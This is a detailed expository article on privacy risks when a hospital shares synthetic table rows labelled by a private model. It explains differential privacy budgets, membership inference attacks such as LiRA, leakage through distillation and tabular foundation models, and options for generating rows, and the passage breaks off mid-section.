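# Sharing private tabular data as synthetic rows labelled by a private model: privacy and utility

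## What is shared, what is kept back, and how privacy is measured

Hospitals, insurers and statistics offices hold tables from which outsiders could train useful prediction models, but confidentiality rules often forbid sharing them. They could instead share synthetic data, which are made-up records that stand in for the real ones. In one approach, a generator makes up the input columns of each row, and a model trained on the real records fills in the outcome column. The data holder then shares only the finished synthetic table.

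The survey *Synthetic Tabular Data* (Cormode, Maddock and colleagues, 2025) explains that a synthetic table may leak facts about the people in the source data if it closely resembles that data, but is a poor replacement if it does not.

### The hospital and its four steps

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patient records, one per patient, and wants to let outsiders predict readmission. Each record holds some features (age, length of stay, number of earlier admissions, a few laboratory values) and a label for whether the patient came back within 30 days. These records are private and stay in the hospital.

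1. The hospital gives the private records to a labelling model, or teacher, which learns how readmission depends on the features.
2. A generator produces synthetic rows, say 500 of them, with the readmission column still empty.
3. The labelling model predicts an outcome for each synthetic row, and the hospital writes the prediction into the empty column.
4. The hospital shares the completed table, the labelled release.

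The recipient gets a spreadsheet of synthetic rows. One row might describe a 71-year-old who spent six days in hospital, had two earlier admissions and was readmitted. The row need not match any real patient, and "readmitted" is the labelling model's prediction. The recipient never sees the 1,000 records or the labelling model. They use the spreadsheet to train their own model, called the student, which they then use on real patients elsewhere.

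The most direct study of this scheme is *TabPATE* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026), which divides the private records among many teachers and releases the winner of their noisy vote as the label. Its teachers and students are tabular foundation models, so "learning" in the steps above works differently. A conventional classifier learns by adjusting its weights to fit the hospital's table, whereas a tabular foundation model such as TabPFN keeps the weights its developers fixed during pretraining. The user gives the model labelled rows together with a new, unlabelled row, and it predicts the missing label. This is called in-context learning, and the labelled rows are the context.

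A recipient can therefore use the labelled release directly as the context for each new patient, without any training. For the hospital, though, a context of real patient records is as sensitive as a training set, because every prediction depends on it.

### Two meanings of "private model"

"Private model" has two meanings. A model may be called private because its training data are private, or because the hospital keeps it on its own servers. Neither guarantees that its predictions are private, because the model may have memorised individual patients and any prediction may reveal something about them. A model may also be called private because its outputs satisfy differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the probability of any output.

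Keeping real records away from the student does not by itself guarantee privacy. *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) tested this for model distillation, the general practice of training a student on a teacher's predictions. Its attacks showed that distillation alone gives only limited privacy.

TabPATE involves both senses of "private". Each individual teacher is private only in the weak sense, because it is an ordinary model with real records in its context. Noise in the teachers' vote makes the released labels differentially private. The raw votes don't have this protection, so the hospital must not release them.

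### How a record can leak

A patient's record can mark the release through the feature values or through the labels.

The obvious way for private data to leak is through the feature channel. If the generator has learned from the private records, it may reproduce one of them exactly or nearly. A 34-year-old with a rare disease and an eleven-week hospital stay is recognisable from those features, whatever the label.

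Now suppose no row closely resembles that patient, but the labelling model has memorised the case. The patient was readmitted within 30 days, and the model saw few other young people with very long stays, so it tends to label any synthetic row of that kind "readmitted". Someone who finds a cluster of these unexpected labels has learned something about the patient. Jagielski and colleagues showed that this leak, the label channel, is real. Their attacks worked even when nobody had queried the teacher on a training record, as long as the private data strongly influenced its predictions on the inputs that were queried.

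The hospital can close the feature channel completely by drawing the rows from publicly known ranges, such as an age between 0 and 110, without looking at any record. Wahdany and colleagues do this in most of their experiments. The label channel has to stay open, because the labels are then the only part of the release that carries information about readmission. The hospital can only limit how much they depend on any one patient. If its generator uses the private records, the hospital has to limit both channels and add up the privacy losses.

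### Differential privacy

Older privacy rules set conditions on the released table itself. One of them, k-anonymity, requires every released record to match at least k − 1 others. As Cormode and colleagues point out, a synthetic table can satisfy this rule while exposing every real record, simply by repeating each one k times. Differential privacy (DP) instead constrains the procedure that makes the table.

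Imagine two runs of the hospital's procedure, one on all 1,000 records and one on the same records with a single patient removed. Two tables that differ by one record in this way are neighbours. A randomised procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

The inequality must hold in both directions, since either table can be D. The probabilities come only from the procedure's random noise. When δ is zero, ε caps the ratio between the two probabilities. At ε = 1, no release can be more than 2.72 times as likely with a given patient in the table as without. δ is a small allowance for exceeding that cap. Common advice is to keep δ below one divided by the number of records, which is 0.001 for the hospital. Wahdany and colleagues use 0.00001. Together, ε and δ are the privacy budget,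 and smaller values mean stronger protection.

The definition makes no assumption about the attacker's knowledge. It covers someone who already holds the other 999 records and has unlimited computing power.

The privacy guarantee depends on what counts as one record. In *CoRTeC*, a method for releasing complete DP synthetic tables, Nnona (2026) notes that the guarantee protects a row, and that it protects a person only if each person contributes one row. If people contribute several, the ε per person is the stated ε times the largest number of rows that anyone contributes. This matters for readmission data, because the patients of most interest have repeated stays. If the hospital stored one row per stay, with up to three stays for each patient, a release at ε = 1 would give a patient only the protection of ε = 3.

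The hospital relies on two properties of DP. Under composition, procedures that read the same records draw on one budget, and their epsilons and deltas add up. *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022), a textbook chapter, compares the budget to a sum of money that a designer divides among the parts of a system. If the hospital sets ε = 2 and spends 0.2 on noisy column statistics to guide the generator, it has 1.8 left for the labels. The privacy proof for TabPATE has just this form: a chosen share of epsilon goes to column statistics, the rest goes to labelling, and each part receives half of delta. The adding continues over time, too. A second release about the same patients next year, again at ε = 2, brings the total to 4. (Simple addition is a safe upper limit. Finer theorems give smaller totals when a procedure takes many small steps.)

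Post-processing is any computation on a DP output that does not use the private records again, and it uses no more of the privacy budget. The recipient can therefore train, publish and keep using any number of student models. A computation that uses the records again is not post-processing. For example, if the hospital makes ten releases, tests each on its real patients and shares the most accurate one, the budget must cover that choice because it depends on the private records.

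### What epsilon allows an attacker to do

Most people don't know how much privacy an epsilon of 2 provides, so it is usually explained in terms of membership inference. In this attack, someone who has a person's full record tries to tell whether it is among the private records, here the hospital's table. If the table covers only people with one disease, a correct "yes" reveals the person's diagnosis.

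Two rates describe such an attacker. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real members whom the attacker correctly names as members, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members whom the attacker wrongly names. Pure DP, meaning δ = 0, ties the two together. The answer "member" can be at most e^ε times as likely when the record is in the table as when it is out, so TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR. The same holds for the answer "non-member", so 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR). Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, rearrange and add two inequalities of this kind to get

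TPR − FPR ≤ (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1).

The left-hand side is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. A non-zero δ adds 2δ to the numerator, which is negligible when δ is 0.00001. *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) notes that the bound is tight, meaning that an attacker can reach it in some cases.

| Epsilon | Largest possible TPR − FPR | Largest possible TPR at 1% FPR | Highest a 10% suspicion can rise |
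|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 2.7% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.76 | 7.4% | 45% |
| 10 | above 0.999 | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |

The third column applies the first inequality at a fixed FPR, a use of DP that Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019) set out in *That which we call private*. At ε = 10 the first inequality no longer binds, so the figure comes from the second. The column shows that ε = 1 gives stronger protection than the gap of 0.46 suggests. An attacker can reach that gap only by wrongly naming about 27% of non-members, and one who wrongly names only 1% can identify at most 2.7% of the patients. The last column gives the same limit as a change of belief, for an attacker who initially thinks it 10% likely that the target is in the table. The blog *Ted is writing things* works through this case at ε = 7, where that belief can rise above 99%.

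At ε = 10, the worst-case guarantee is almost gone. The factor e^ε is about 22,000, and the formula permits an attacker who identifies practically every patient and hardly ever mistakes an outsider for a patient. Humphries and colleagues also conclude that values of 10 and above give no worst-case protection on this measure. A hospital that publishes at ε = 10 cannot cite the theorem to tell its patients that an attack will fail. This matters for the scheme because Wahdany and colleagues evaluate it at ε = 1 and ε = 10 and get their best accuracy at 10.

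An attack at ε = 10 may still fail. Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*, observe that known attacks often fail against models with large epsilons, although the formal guarantee at ε = 7 or more is "essentially vacuous". They attribute this to the difference between the worst-case attacker, who knows every record but one, and a realistic attacker, who knows only what sort of population the records came from. They analyse an attacker who knows a group twice the size of the table, from which the data holder drew the records at random. For certain populations, one standard DP procedure with ε = 7.5 limits this weaker attacker to at most 52.5% correct guesses, compared with 50% for random guessing. That is the limit ε = 0.1 would guarantee. The hospital cannot assume the same 75-fold improvement for a noisy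 vote over its own patients, because the result covers only that procedure and those populations. The case for safety at ε = 10 therefore rests mostly on tests with known attacks.

Epsilons are comparable only at the same delta. Kulynych, in *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ! Reporting privacy guarantees in machine learning*, points out that a procedure with Gaussian noise at ε = 6 can be less private than one at ε = 8. Partly for this reason, Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *(ε, δ) Considered Harmful*, recommend reporting Gaussian differential privacy instead. The membership bound assumes that members and non-members come from the same population. Humphries and colleagues give the example of a city where all the members come from one hospital and all the non-members from the others. The model then reveals what the first hospital's patients have in common, and an attacker can use that to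 do better than the bound allows, because DP limits the effect of a single record, not the combined effect of a thousand similar ones.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

Researchers usually measure how well attackers do in practice with the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. Simpler attacks guess "member" whenever the model's confidence is high, because models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on. But a record that is easy to classify gets a confident prediction whether or not it was in the table, so LiRA estimates the expected confidence for each record separately.

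The attacker gathers data like the hospital's and trains many imitations of the target model, known as shadow models, half on a table that includes the target patient's record and half on one that leaves it out. Each shadow model assigns a probability p to the patient's true outcome. The attacker converts this to log(p / (1 − p)), which makes the values roughly bell-shaped, and fits one normal curve to the models trained with the record and another to those trained without it. The attacker then queries the target model and computes how much more likely its output is under the first curve than under the second. For example, if the shadow models assign the true outcome about 90% with the record and about 60% without it, and the target model assigns it 88%, the patient's record was probably in the target model's training table.

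Shadow models take little compute with in-context learning, because each one is the same frozen model with a different context. Wahdany and colleagues used 128. The attack on a labelled release targets the student model.

Carlini and colleagues also changed how the field reports results. They recommend fixing a low FPR and reporting the TPR there, because average accuracy doesn't show whether an attack can identify anyone with confidence. They compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else, and the other is right 50.05% of the time about anybody. Both have the same average accuracy, but the first is a serious breach and the second is useless. In a real test, a simple attack on one of their image classifiers reached 60% accuracy but found no members when they held its FPR to 0.1%.

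Wahdany and colleagues fix the FPR at 1%, which is higher than Carlini and colleagues prefer but sensible for small tables. With 1,000 outsiders to test on, an FPR of 0.1% would depend on a single person. Random guessing gives a TPR of 1% at this setting. Against TabPFN with unprotected records in its context, LiRA's TPR averaged 9.9% over five datasets. At that rate, an attacker who tested all 1,000 of the hospital's patients and 1,000 outsiders would correctly name 99 patients and wrongly name 10 outsiders. A DP release at ε = 1 would limit any attack, including ones not yet invented, to correctly naming about 27 patients at the same FPR. LiRA alone can't establish such a limit, because a stronger attack may exist.

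Testing an attack on equal numbers of patients and outsiders also makes its accusations look more reliable than they would be in a population with few patients. If the 1,000 patients live in a town of 100,000 and the attacker tests everybody, the same rates produce 99 correct accusations and 990 false ones. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) raise this objection to earlier evaluations of LiRA. In their experiments, mostly on image classifiers, LiRA's positive guesses often became much less reliable when members made up 10% or less of the pool and the attacker had to set the threshold from shadow models alone. Training the target model to avoid overfitting weakened the attack further.

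## What the labels reveal when the labelling model has no privacy guarantee

A student model is trained on the labelling model's outputs, without access to the private records. Several published privacy defences relied on those outputs to convey general patterns but not information about individuals. To isolate the labels' effect on privacy, suppose the hospital draws its synthetic rows from public ranges, so that nothing can leak through the feature values.

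### How one patient can change one label

A nearest-neighbour model is a very simple teacher that gives each synthetic row the outcome of the most similar private record. In this example, similarity is straight-line distance, with one year of age counting as much as one day in hospital. The 34-year-old who stayed eleven weeks (77 days) came back within the month. The nearest other record belongs to a 58-year-old who stayed 49 days and did not come back. The generator now produces a row with age 40 and a 70-day stay.

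This row is √(6² + 7²), or about 9.2, from the 34-year-old and √(18² + 21²), or about 27.7, from the 58-year-old, so the teacher labels it "readmitted". If the hospital removes the 34-year-old from the table, the label becomes "not readmitted". An attacker who knows the other 999 records can work out both labels in advance and tell from the released one whether the patient is in the table. The probability of "readmitted" is 1 with the patient and 0 without, which no finite epsilon permits unless delta is 1.

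One yes-or-no label on an invented row was enough to cause the leak, without a real feature value or a probability. Such leaks mostly affect unusual people. The record of a 70-year-old with a five-day stay has many near neighbours, so it determines almost no labels, while the 34-year-old's record determines the label for a large, nearly empty region. Rows spread evenly over the public ranges fall in that region more often than real patients do.

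Most teacher models base each label on many records, which weakens the effect, and few attackers know 999 records. Experiments are needed to measure how much leaks in practice.

### Attacking the student

A student is computed entirely from the teacher's answers, so the best possible attack on the student can't do better than the best possible attack on the teacher. Nobody had measured well how much less a student leaks than its teacher. Earlier work used a simple threshold on the student's confidence, which is a much weaker test than LiRA.

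Jagielski and colleagues used two tabular datasets. Purchase100 holds shopping histories sorted into 100 types of customer, and Texas100 holds Texas hospital discharge records labelled with one of 100 procedures. They took 20,000 records from each dataset for the teacher and another 20,000 for the student. The teacher, a small neural network, gave every student row a probability for each of the 100 classes, and the student trained on those probabilities. They ran similar tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and on a text corpus. The attacker knows the student's rows, as anyone who receives a labelled release would.

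In the stronger version of their attack, the attacker imitates the whole pipeline many times. Each time, the attacker trains a shadow teacher with or without the target record, has it label the student rows, and trains a shadow student on the labelled rows. LiRA then compares the real student's confidence on the target record with that of the two groups of shadow students. The researchers attacked more than 1,000 models, which let them measure the attack's accuracy on each record with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

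Distillation helped on average, lowering both overall attack accuracy and the TPR at low FPRs. But for 5% of records (1,000 people out of 20,000), accuracy fell by less than 5 points on Purchase100 and by less than 4 on Texas100. Some of these records may have been hard to attack in the first place, in which case a small drop is no cause for alarm. The record-by-record comparison is stronger evidence, and the researchers conclude from it that the most vulnerable records often gained only slightly more protection.

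Other records gained much more protection, even when they had been just as exposed to begin with. A hospital can't tell from the average which patients are in which group. But records that were easy to find through the teacher tended to be easy to find through the student too, so a more private teacher should also give a more private student.

### Attacking the answers alone

Jagielski and colleagues traced the leak with a second attack, which uses only the teacher's outputs on rows other than the target. For each target record and student row, the attacker compares the outputs on that row from shadow teachers trained with the target and from those trained without it. The attacker then multiplies the resulting likelihood ratios across all the rows to get one score for the target.

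In this plain form, the attack did no better than chance on CIFAR-10, because any given target has no influence on most rows, and those rows only add noise. The attack worked once the attacker tracked the probability of the target's class on each row, regardless of the row's own class, and kept only the ten rows that the target influences most. It then found 0.1% of members at a false positive rate of 0.01%, ten times the rate of random guessing.

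One of their examples is a photograph of a red parrot. The attack used the teacher's answers on ten other images to infer, with 73% accuracy, whether the parrot had been in the teacher's training set. Only two of the ten images showed birds. The others had similar red tones, and training on the parrot had shifted the teacher's predictions for such images slightly towards "bird". By analogy, training on the record of the 34-year-old with the eleven-week stay could raise the predicted readmission risk for synthetic rows that share only a long stay with that patient.

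On the tabular data, the answers-only attack was weaker on average than a direct attack on the teacher, but many records stayed nearly as identifiable as under the direct attack. Texas100, the dataset closest to the hospital's situation, had the worst result, with the records most exposed in the teacher remaining exposed through its answers on other people's rows. The attack also takes little computation. The researchers trained 8,000 models for each tabular dataset in less than a week on one graphics processor, and the answers-only attack began to beat guessing with about 100 models.

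The student was easier to attack than the answers it had learned from, although training on those answers can't add any information about the private records. The researchers' explanation is that a student interpolates between the answers, so its prediction at the target's own features combines weak signals from many rows. An attacker with only the answers has to find and weigh those signals one by one. Keeping the student secret would not help the hospital, because anyone with the labelled release can train their own.

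Work on language models has since found the same kind of leak. In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) studied a form of distillation in which the student writes its own answer to a question and learns to match the word probabilities of a teacher that also has a confidential reference answer. The student never receives the reference. Their attack reached an average AUC of 0.875 over fifteen students in mathematics, medicine and programming. AUC is the chance that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Existing attacks averaged 0.614 even when the researchers picked the best one for each student, so a failed attack may only mean that it was the wrong attack. The students also trained on the questions, so some of the signal may come from the questions rather than the reference answers.

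*On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation* (2025), which compares a Llama teacher with a smaller Llama student, provides weaker evidence. The attack was right only about the student in 16.3% of the test data, all of it members, and right only about the teacher in another 14.4%, all of it non-members. The paper concludes that the teacher protects members better, but the same pattern would appear if the attack simply predicted "member" more often for the student.

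### Duplicates, poisoning and temperature

Jagielski and colleagues also looked for conditions that make the leak larger or smaller, using only the CIFAR-10 images.

The researchers had removed 5,275 near-copies from the data. When they put these back, the answers-only attack improved markedly on teacher records that had a near-copy among the student's rows. A synthetic row that matches a real patient works the same way, because labelling it amounts to querying the teacher on that patient. Such matches can occur by chance even when the generator uses public ranges, particularly in a table with only a few coarse columns.

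Poisoning means adding false records to the private table. When an attacker added records with flipped labels, the target records became easier to identify in the teacher. The leak through the teacher's answers grew correspondingly, so distillation neither weakened nor strengthened the effect. A single hospital's records are hard to poison, but a registry that accepts submissions from many clinics is at greater risk.

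Temperature is a setting that flattens or sharpens the teacher's probabilities. The teacher computes a raw score, or logit, for each class and divides it by the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities. Suppose "readmitted" leads the only other class by 2 points. Its probability is 88% at temperature 1, 62% at 4, and practically 100% at 0.1. Lowering the temperature from 4 to 0.1 cut the attack's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% to about a quarter of its earlier value, with little change in the student's accuracy. An earlier study found instead that high temperatures protect privacy, but Jagielski and colleagues suspect that the very high temperatures in that study simply made its students less accurate.

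Flattening gives no protection if the hospital releases the probabilities themselves, because a recipient can undo it. A probability of 62% corresponds to a lead of 0.5 points, and multiplying by 4 restores the original 2. Sharpening to a temperature of 0.1 leaves almost nothing except the winning class, which is close to releasing a hard label.

### Hard labels and synthetic rows

In these experiments, the student's rows were real records from the same source as the private ones, and each label was a full list of probabilities. The hospital would instead share synthetic rows with one hard label each, and there is much less evidence for that case.

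Probabilities can reveal more than hard labels. If the teacher is linear, its raw score for a row is a weighted sum of the row's columns. The recipient can convert each released probability back to a raw score, which gives one equation in the unknown weights. With as many independent equations as weights, the recipient can solve for the teacher exactly and then attack it as if the hospital had published it. From a hard label, the recipient learns only whether the score is above or below zero, which narrows down the weights but doesn't determine them.

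In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained a student model on the outputs of a teacher that had memorised about 2,000 records. The records had 1,600 input columns and completely random labels, so there was no pattern to learn. The student received the teacher's raw scores for 80% of the records, which gave just over 1,600 equations, slightly more than the number of columns. It then reproduced the labels of the remaining 20%, which it had never seen, with at least 99% accuracy. The result was weaker for a language model that had memorised 6,000 random number sequences, each randomly assigned one of 1,000 classes. A student trained on its probabilities for 80% of the sequences classified 65% of the rest correctly, against 0.1% for guessing. Some of the leaked information is in the tiny probabilities of the classes the teacher did not pick, and setting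 these to zero made the students worse at recovering held-out records.

Their students did no better than guessing when trained on class labels alone. This was almost inevitable, because the students' rows were records the teacher had memorised. The hard labels on those rows were just the original random labels, and one random label gives no information about another. A synthetic row has no original label, so its hard label is the teacher's prediction, which in the nearest-neighbour case depended on one patient. The experiment therefore doesn't show that hard labels are safe for synthetic rows.

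Hard labels are still a better choice than probabilities. For a yes-or-no outcome, 500 hard labels hold at most 500 bits of information about the whole private table, while 500 probabilities with several decimal places can hold many times that. But hard labels could still reveal whether a particular patient is in the table, because that takes only one bit.

In *Synthetic Image Learning*, Lomurno and Matteucci (2024) report "almost complete immunity" to membership inference for students trained on generated images that a teacher had labelled with probabilities. Over nine image datasets, six of them medical, the attack's AUC was between 0.50 and 0.53 on the students and between 0.50 and 0.64 on the teachers. But they used an older attack, whose ten shadow models imitated the teacher's training rather than the student's, and they report only averages. The attack's AUC was below 0.55 even on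 five of the nine teachers, although all nine had trained directly on the real images. An average near 0.5 from such a weak attack is consistent with a few patients being badly exposed. Neither study runs a record-by-record attack on hard labels for synthetic table rows, which is the test the hospital would want.

### Tabular foundation models as teachers

A tabular foundation model used as the teacher with patient records in its context can leak a lot of information about those records. Wahdany and colleagues attacked TabPFN in this setting under four scenarios, which differ in whether the attacker receives hard labels or probabilities and whether the attacker can add records to the context.

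| Attack | Model returns | Attacker adds records | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | hard labels | no | 0.55 | 1.4% |
| LiRA | probabilities | no | 0.73 | 9.9% |
| Brainwash | hard labels | yes | 0.81 | 29.7% |
| LiRA with poisoning | probabilities | yes | 0.96 | 75.4% |

The perturbation attack makes small random changes to the target's features and counts how often the predicted label stays the same, since predictions for members tend to be more stable. Brainwash adds copies of the target with the wrong label to the context until the prediction flips. This takes more copies for a member because its correct record is also in the context. The last attack inserts 20 mislabelled copies and then runs LiRA.

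In all four attacks, the attacker queries the model about the target record itself. The hospital would not allow this, because it keeps the labelling model and shares only labels on synthetic rows. The table therefore measures how much the labelling model could leak, and a release would normally leak less. The table is also the best available evidence on hard labels for tabular data. An attacker who can only read hard labels scores 1.4%, barely above the 1% from guessing, and changing the settings of the perturbation attack made little difference on one credit dataset. If the attacker can also add records, hard labels alone are enough to reach 29.7%.

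The paper's main table gives passive LiRA an average TPR of 9.9%, but an appendix table gives 17.3% for what appears to be the same attack on the same five datasets, with the same average AUC of 0.73. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The higher average is largely due to Vehicle, where the attack found 64.3% of members. The other four datasets average 5.6%, and Blood Transfusion is at 1.1%, which is close to guessing. With this much variation between datasets, neither average is a good guide to how much a new table would leak.

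More records do not reliably prevent membership inference. At a 1% false positive rate, passive LiRA still identified 10.4% of members on Electricity, which has 38,474 records, and 3.8% on Adult Income, which has 48,842. Datasets with more features also tended to be more exposed.

Averaging over records can also understate the risk to individual patients. In *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model*, Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues (2026) ran LiRA on two newer models, TabPFN v3 and TabICL v2, using 1,014 clinical records from a maternal health dataset. They drew 4,000 different contexts of 507 records each, so that every record was in exactly half of them, and computed an AUC for each record separately. The mean AUC was 0.69 for TabPFN and 0.71 for TabICL, but the most exposed 5% of records, about 50 patients, had an AUC of at least 0.86 with TabPFN and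 0.98 with TabICL. For the most exposed record, attack accuracy approached 100% on both models. These attacks also used the model's probabilities on the patient's own record, so they measure leakage from the teacher rather than from a release of synthetic rows.

Patient data may also end up in the model's weights if the hospital fine-tunes it, meaning that it continues the developers' training on its own records. Capano and Böhler (2026), in *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning*, tested a model called ConTextTab for this. They filled the context with copies of one record, each with a different candidate label. The context therefore gave no hint of the true label, and any preference for it had to come from the weights. They found signs of memorisation in eight of ten tasks, with an AUC of up to 0.67, when they trained on a single task with many passes over the same examples.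 Under realistic training, the signal largely vanished. A hospital that uses the developers' weights unchanged avoids this risk, so its main concern is the data in the context.

### Distillation without the original data

Privacy already motivates some distillation methods for tables. *TabKD* (Pereira, Khadka and Lei, 2026) starts from the example of a hospital that has a good diagnostic model but can't share the patient data it was trained on. The method trains a student model using only synthetic rows and the original model's answers, which is called data-free distillation.

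TabKD first divides each column into eight intervals within which the teacher's predictions are roughly constant. A generator then learns to produce rows that evenly cover every combination of intervals from two columns. A table with 14 columns has 91 pairs of columns, each with 64 combinations, or 5,824 in all. The generator's training also rewards rows on which student and teacher disagree. The teacher labels these rows with probabilities, the student trains on them, and the cycle repeats.

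TabKD's students copy their teachers well. They were tested on four datasets with four kinds of teacher, and in 14 of 16 cases they matched the teacher's predictions more often than students from five competing methods did. Agreement averaged 95% for neural-network teachers and 87 to 89% for the others.

The method keeps the patient records away from whoever trains the student, and its rows need not resemble anyone. But Pereira and colleagues judge it by how faithfully the student copies the teacher, and several of the methods they compare it against were designed for stealing models. A faithful copy may include what the teacher memorised about individuals, and the choice of rows could make this worse. Covering the feature space evenly sends many queries to rare combinations of features, and the reward for disagreement favours rows where the student has not yet learned the teacher's behaviour.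 In the nearest-neighbour example, those are the rows whose labels depend on the 34-year-old. It is unknown whether this happens in practice, because Pereira and colleagues ran no membership attack and offer no formal guarantee.

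## Generating the synthetic rows

Before it labels anything, the hospital has to decide where the feature rows come from. It has five sources to choose from.

| Source of the rows | Privacy cost of the feature values | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The real patients' features | unlimited | publishes most of the private record |
| Public records from the same population | none for the private records | seldom exist |
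| A generator trained on the private records without DP | no known limit | can give away unusual patients |
| Known column ranges | none | many unrealistic rows |
| DP means and variances | a chosen share of epsilon | unreliable for small tables |

### Real rows with protected labels

Instead of using a generator, the hospital could publish its patients' actual features and protect only the outcome column. Label differential privacy formalises this by treating the features as public and applying the usual DP inequality to tables that differ only in one person's label. The oldest method, randomised response, keeps each yes-or-no label with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 1), about 73% at ε = 1, and flips it otherwise.

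This option suits online advertising, where the description of an advertised product is public and only the user's click is private. *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) uses this example. The hospital cannot use this option because its features are also confidential.

Even where the features are public, label noise can protect less than epsilon suggests. *Label differential privacy and private training data release* (Busa-Fekete, Munoz Medina and colleagues, 2023) shows that the guarantee can become arbitrarily weak when the features depend on the labels. Suppose a patient's features are 20 times as common among people who were readmitted as among people who were not. The features alone multiply the odds of readmission by 20, and a noisy label at ε = 1 can multiply them by another 2.72, or about 54 in total. An attacker who starts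 from a readmission rate of 10% would be 69% certain of readmission from the features alone, and could reach 86% after seeing the noisy label.

In most useful datasets, the features that predict the outcome well also reveal it. *On the Pitfalls of Label Differential Privacy* states that label differential privacy gives a strong guarantee exactly when no good classifier exists.

Wu and colleagues accept that label DP cannot limit an attacker's accuracy, but they don't regard this as a failure. In their example, everyone in a group has the same features and the same outcome. If 100 such patients were all readmitted, randomised response at ε = 1 leaves about 73 of their labels correct, and a reader can restore the other 27. But an attacker who knew how features relate to outcomes in general could have guessed all 100 without the release. Label DP limits the attacker's advantage over that best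 guess to 1 − 2/(1 + e^ε), which is 0.46 at ε = 1.

Their experiments fit this account. One model trained on handwritten digits at ε = 0.1 recovered 96.2% of the labels it was meant to protect, but it also correctly labelled 97.0% of new digits. It had learned what digits look like and showed no sign of having memorised individual labels.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues propose replacing some of the real examples with synthetic ones. They find that this gives a much better balance of privacy and accuracy, provided the synthetic examples are realistic. The hospital's scheme replaces all of the real examples.

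### Public rows from the same population

Earlier teacher-ensemble methods took their rows from a public, unlabelled sample of the same population. PromptPATE, a method for prompting language models that TabPATE builds on, works this way. Choosing these rows reveals nothing about the private records, because those records play no part in the choice. The rows are also distributed like those of real patients.

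A hospital seldom has such a sample. Patient records are still sensitive without the readmission column, and the labelled release would publish the remaining columns unchanged. The patients would need to have agreed to that, or their data would need to be public already. Records from another country or an earlier decade may be available, but they describe a different population.

Wahdany and colleagues had to simulate this option for their comparison by holding out 30% of each training set and treating it as public. If that left the teachers with fewer records, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rows.

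### Generators trained without a privacy guarantee

The usual substitute for public rows is a generator that learns from the private records and produces new ones like them. In *Synthetic Data*, Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2022) used a game to test the common assumption that this output is safe because no row belongs to a real person. An attacker picks a target record. The data holder draws all but one row of a table from the population, then flips a coin to decide whether the last row is the target or a random other person. The data holder trains a generator on the table and gives its output to the attacker, who guesses whether the target was in the table. An attacker given the real table would always win, so the attacker's failures measure how much protection the generator adds.

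Stadler and colleagues played this game against five generators, ranging from separate histograms for each column to neural networks. With the three that lacked DP, an attacker could infer with high confidence that an unusual record had been in the table. The two with DP could hide individual records, but they made the data significantly less useful, and it was impossible to predict which patterns would survive. The existing software for both DP generators also contained implementation choices that broke the formal guarantee, so the team had to write corrected versions.

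Much of the recent work concerns diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic records. During training, the model sees records with noise added and learns to predict the noise. It tends to do this better for records it trained on, so an attacker can use the prediction error to guess whether a record was in the training data. An attacker who has only the synthetic table can train a new diffusion model on that table and measure the new model's error instead.

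An attack of this kind won the competition described in *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (2026). Zamanlooy, Bassak and colleagues (2026), in *On Privacy in Data-Space Tabular Diffusion Models*, used it on two generators trained on Czech bank transactions and on diabetes records from 130 US hospitals. The attack became more successful with longer training and much less successful with a larger training table. It also became more successful when the generator produced more rows for each training record. With a small training table, one generator leaked far more once it had produced ten times as many rows as it had trained on. The attackers did not need to know the exact training set-up or have data from an identical population. A hospital with only 1,000 records would therefore be vulnerable, although releasing just 500 rows would reduce the risk.

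How much a generator leaks also depends on its design. In *FERMI* (2026), TabDDPM, which adds noise directly to the table's columns, was the most exposed generator on all three datasets. TabSyn, which first compresses each record into a short code, was considerably less exposed to the same attack. TabDiff leaked strongly on one dataset and hardly at all on another. *Membership Inference over Diffusion-models-based Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025) also found TabDDPM more vulnerable than TabSyn, especially with small training tables.

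Attacks with access only to the synthetic table often have modest average success. *MIA-EPT* (2025) reached an AUC of at most 0.599 on three diffusion generators and found up to 22.0% of members at a false positive rate of 10%, where guessing would find 10%. But a weak result from one attack is poor evidence of safety, because another attack may expose records that the first one misses. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models*, ran eight attacks on 2,565 synthetic tables from nine generators and 57 datasets. No attack had the highest AUC in more than 16.2% of cases. On tables from one generator, many pairs of attacks classified 20 to 40% of the records differently.

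All these leaks are in the feature values, before the hospital has added any labels. Labelling the rows at ε = 1 would not make the whole release private at ε = 1, because the rows themselves were generated without a differential privacy (DP) guarantee. Generators with a DP guarantee, such as AIM and MST, avoid this problem, but they can also produce the outcome column, so they are better seen as an alternative to the whole scheme.

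### Rows drawn from column ranges

Synthetic rows drawn from publicly known column ranges leak nothing about the private data through their feature values, so all of epsilon is available for the labels. Wahdany and colleagues draw each value either uniformly over its range or from a bell curve centred on the midpoint.
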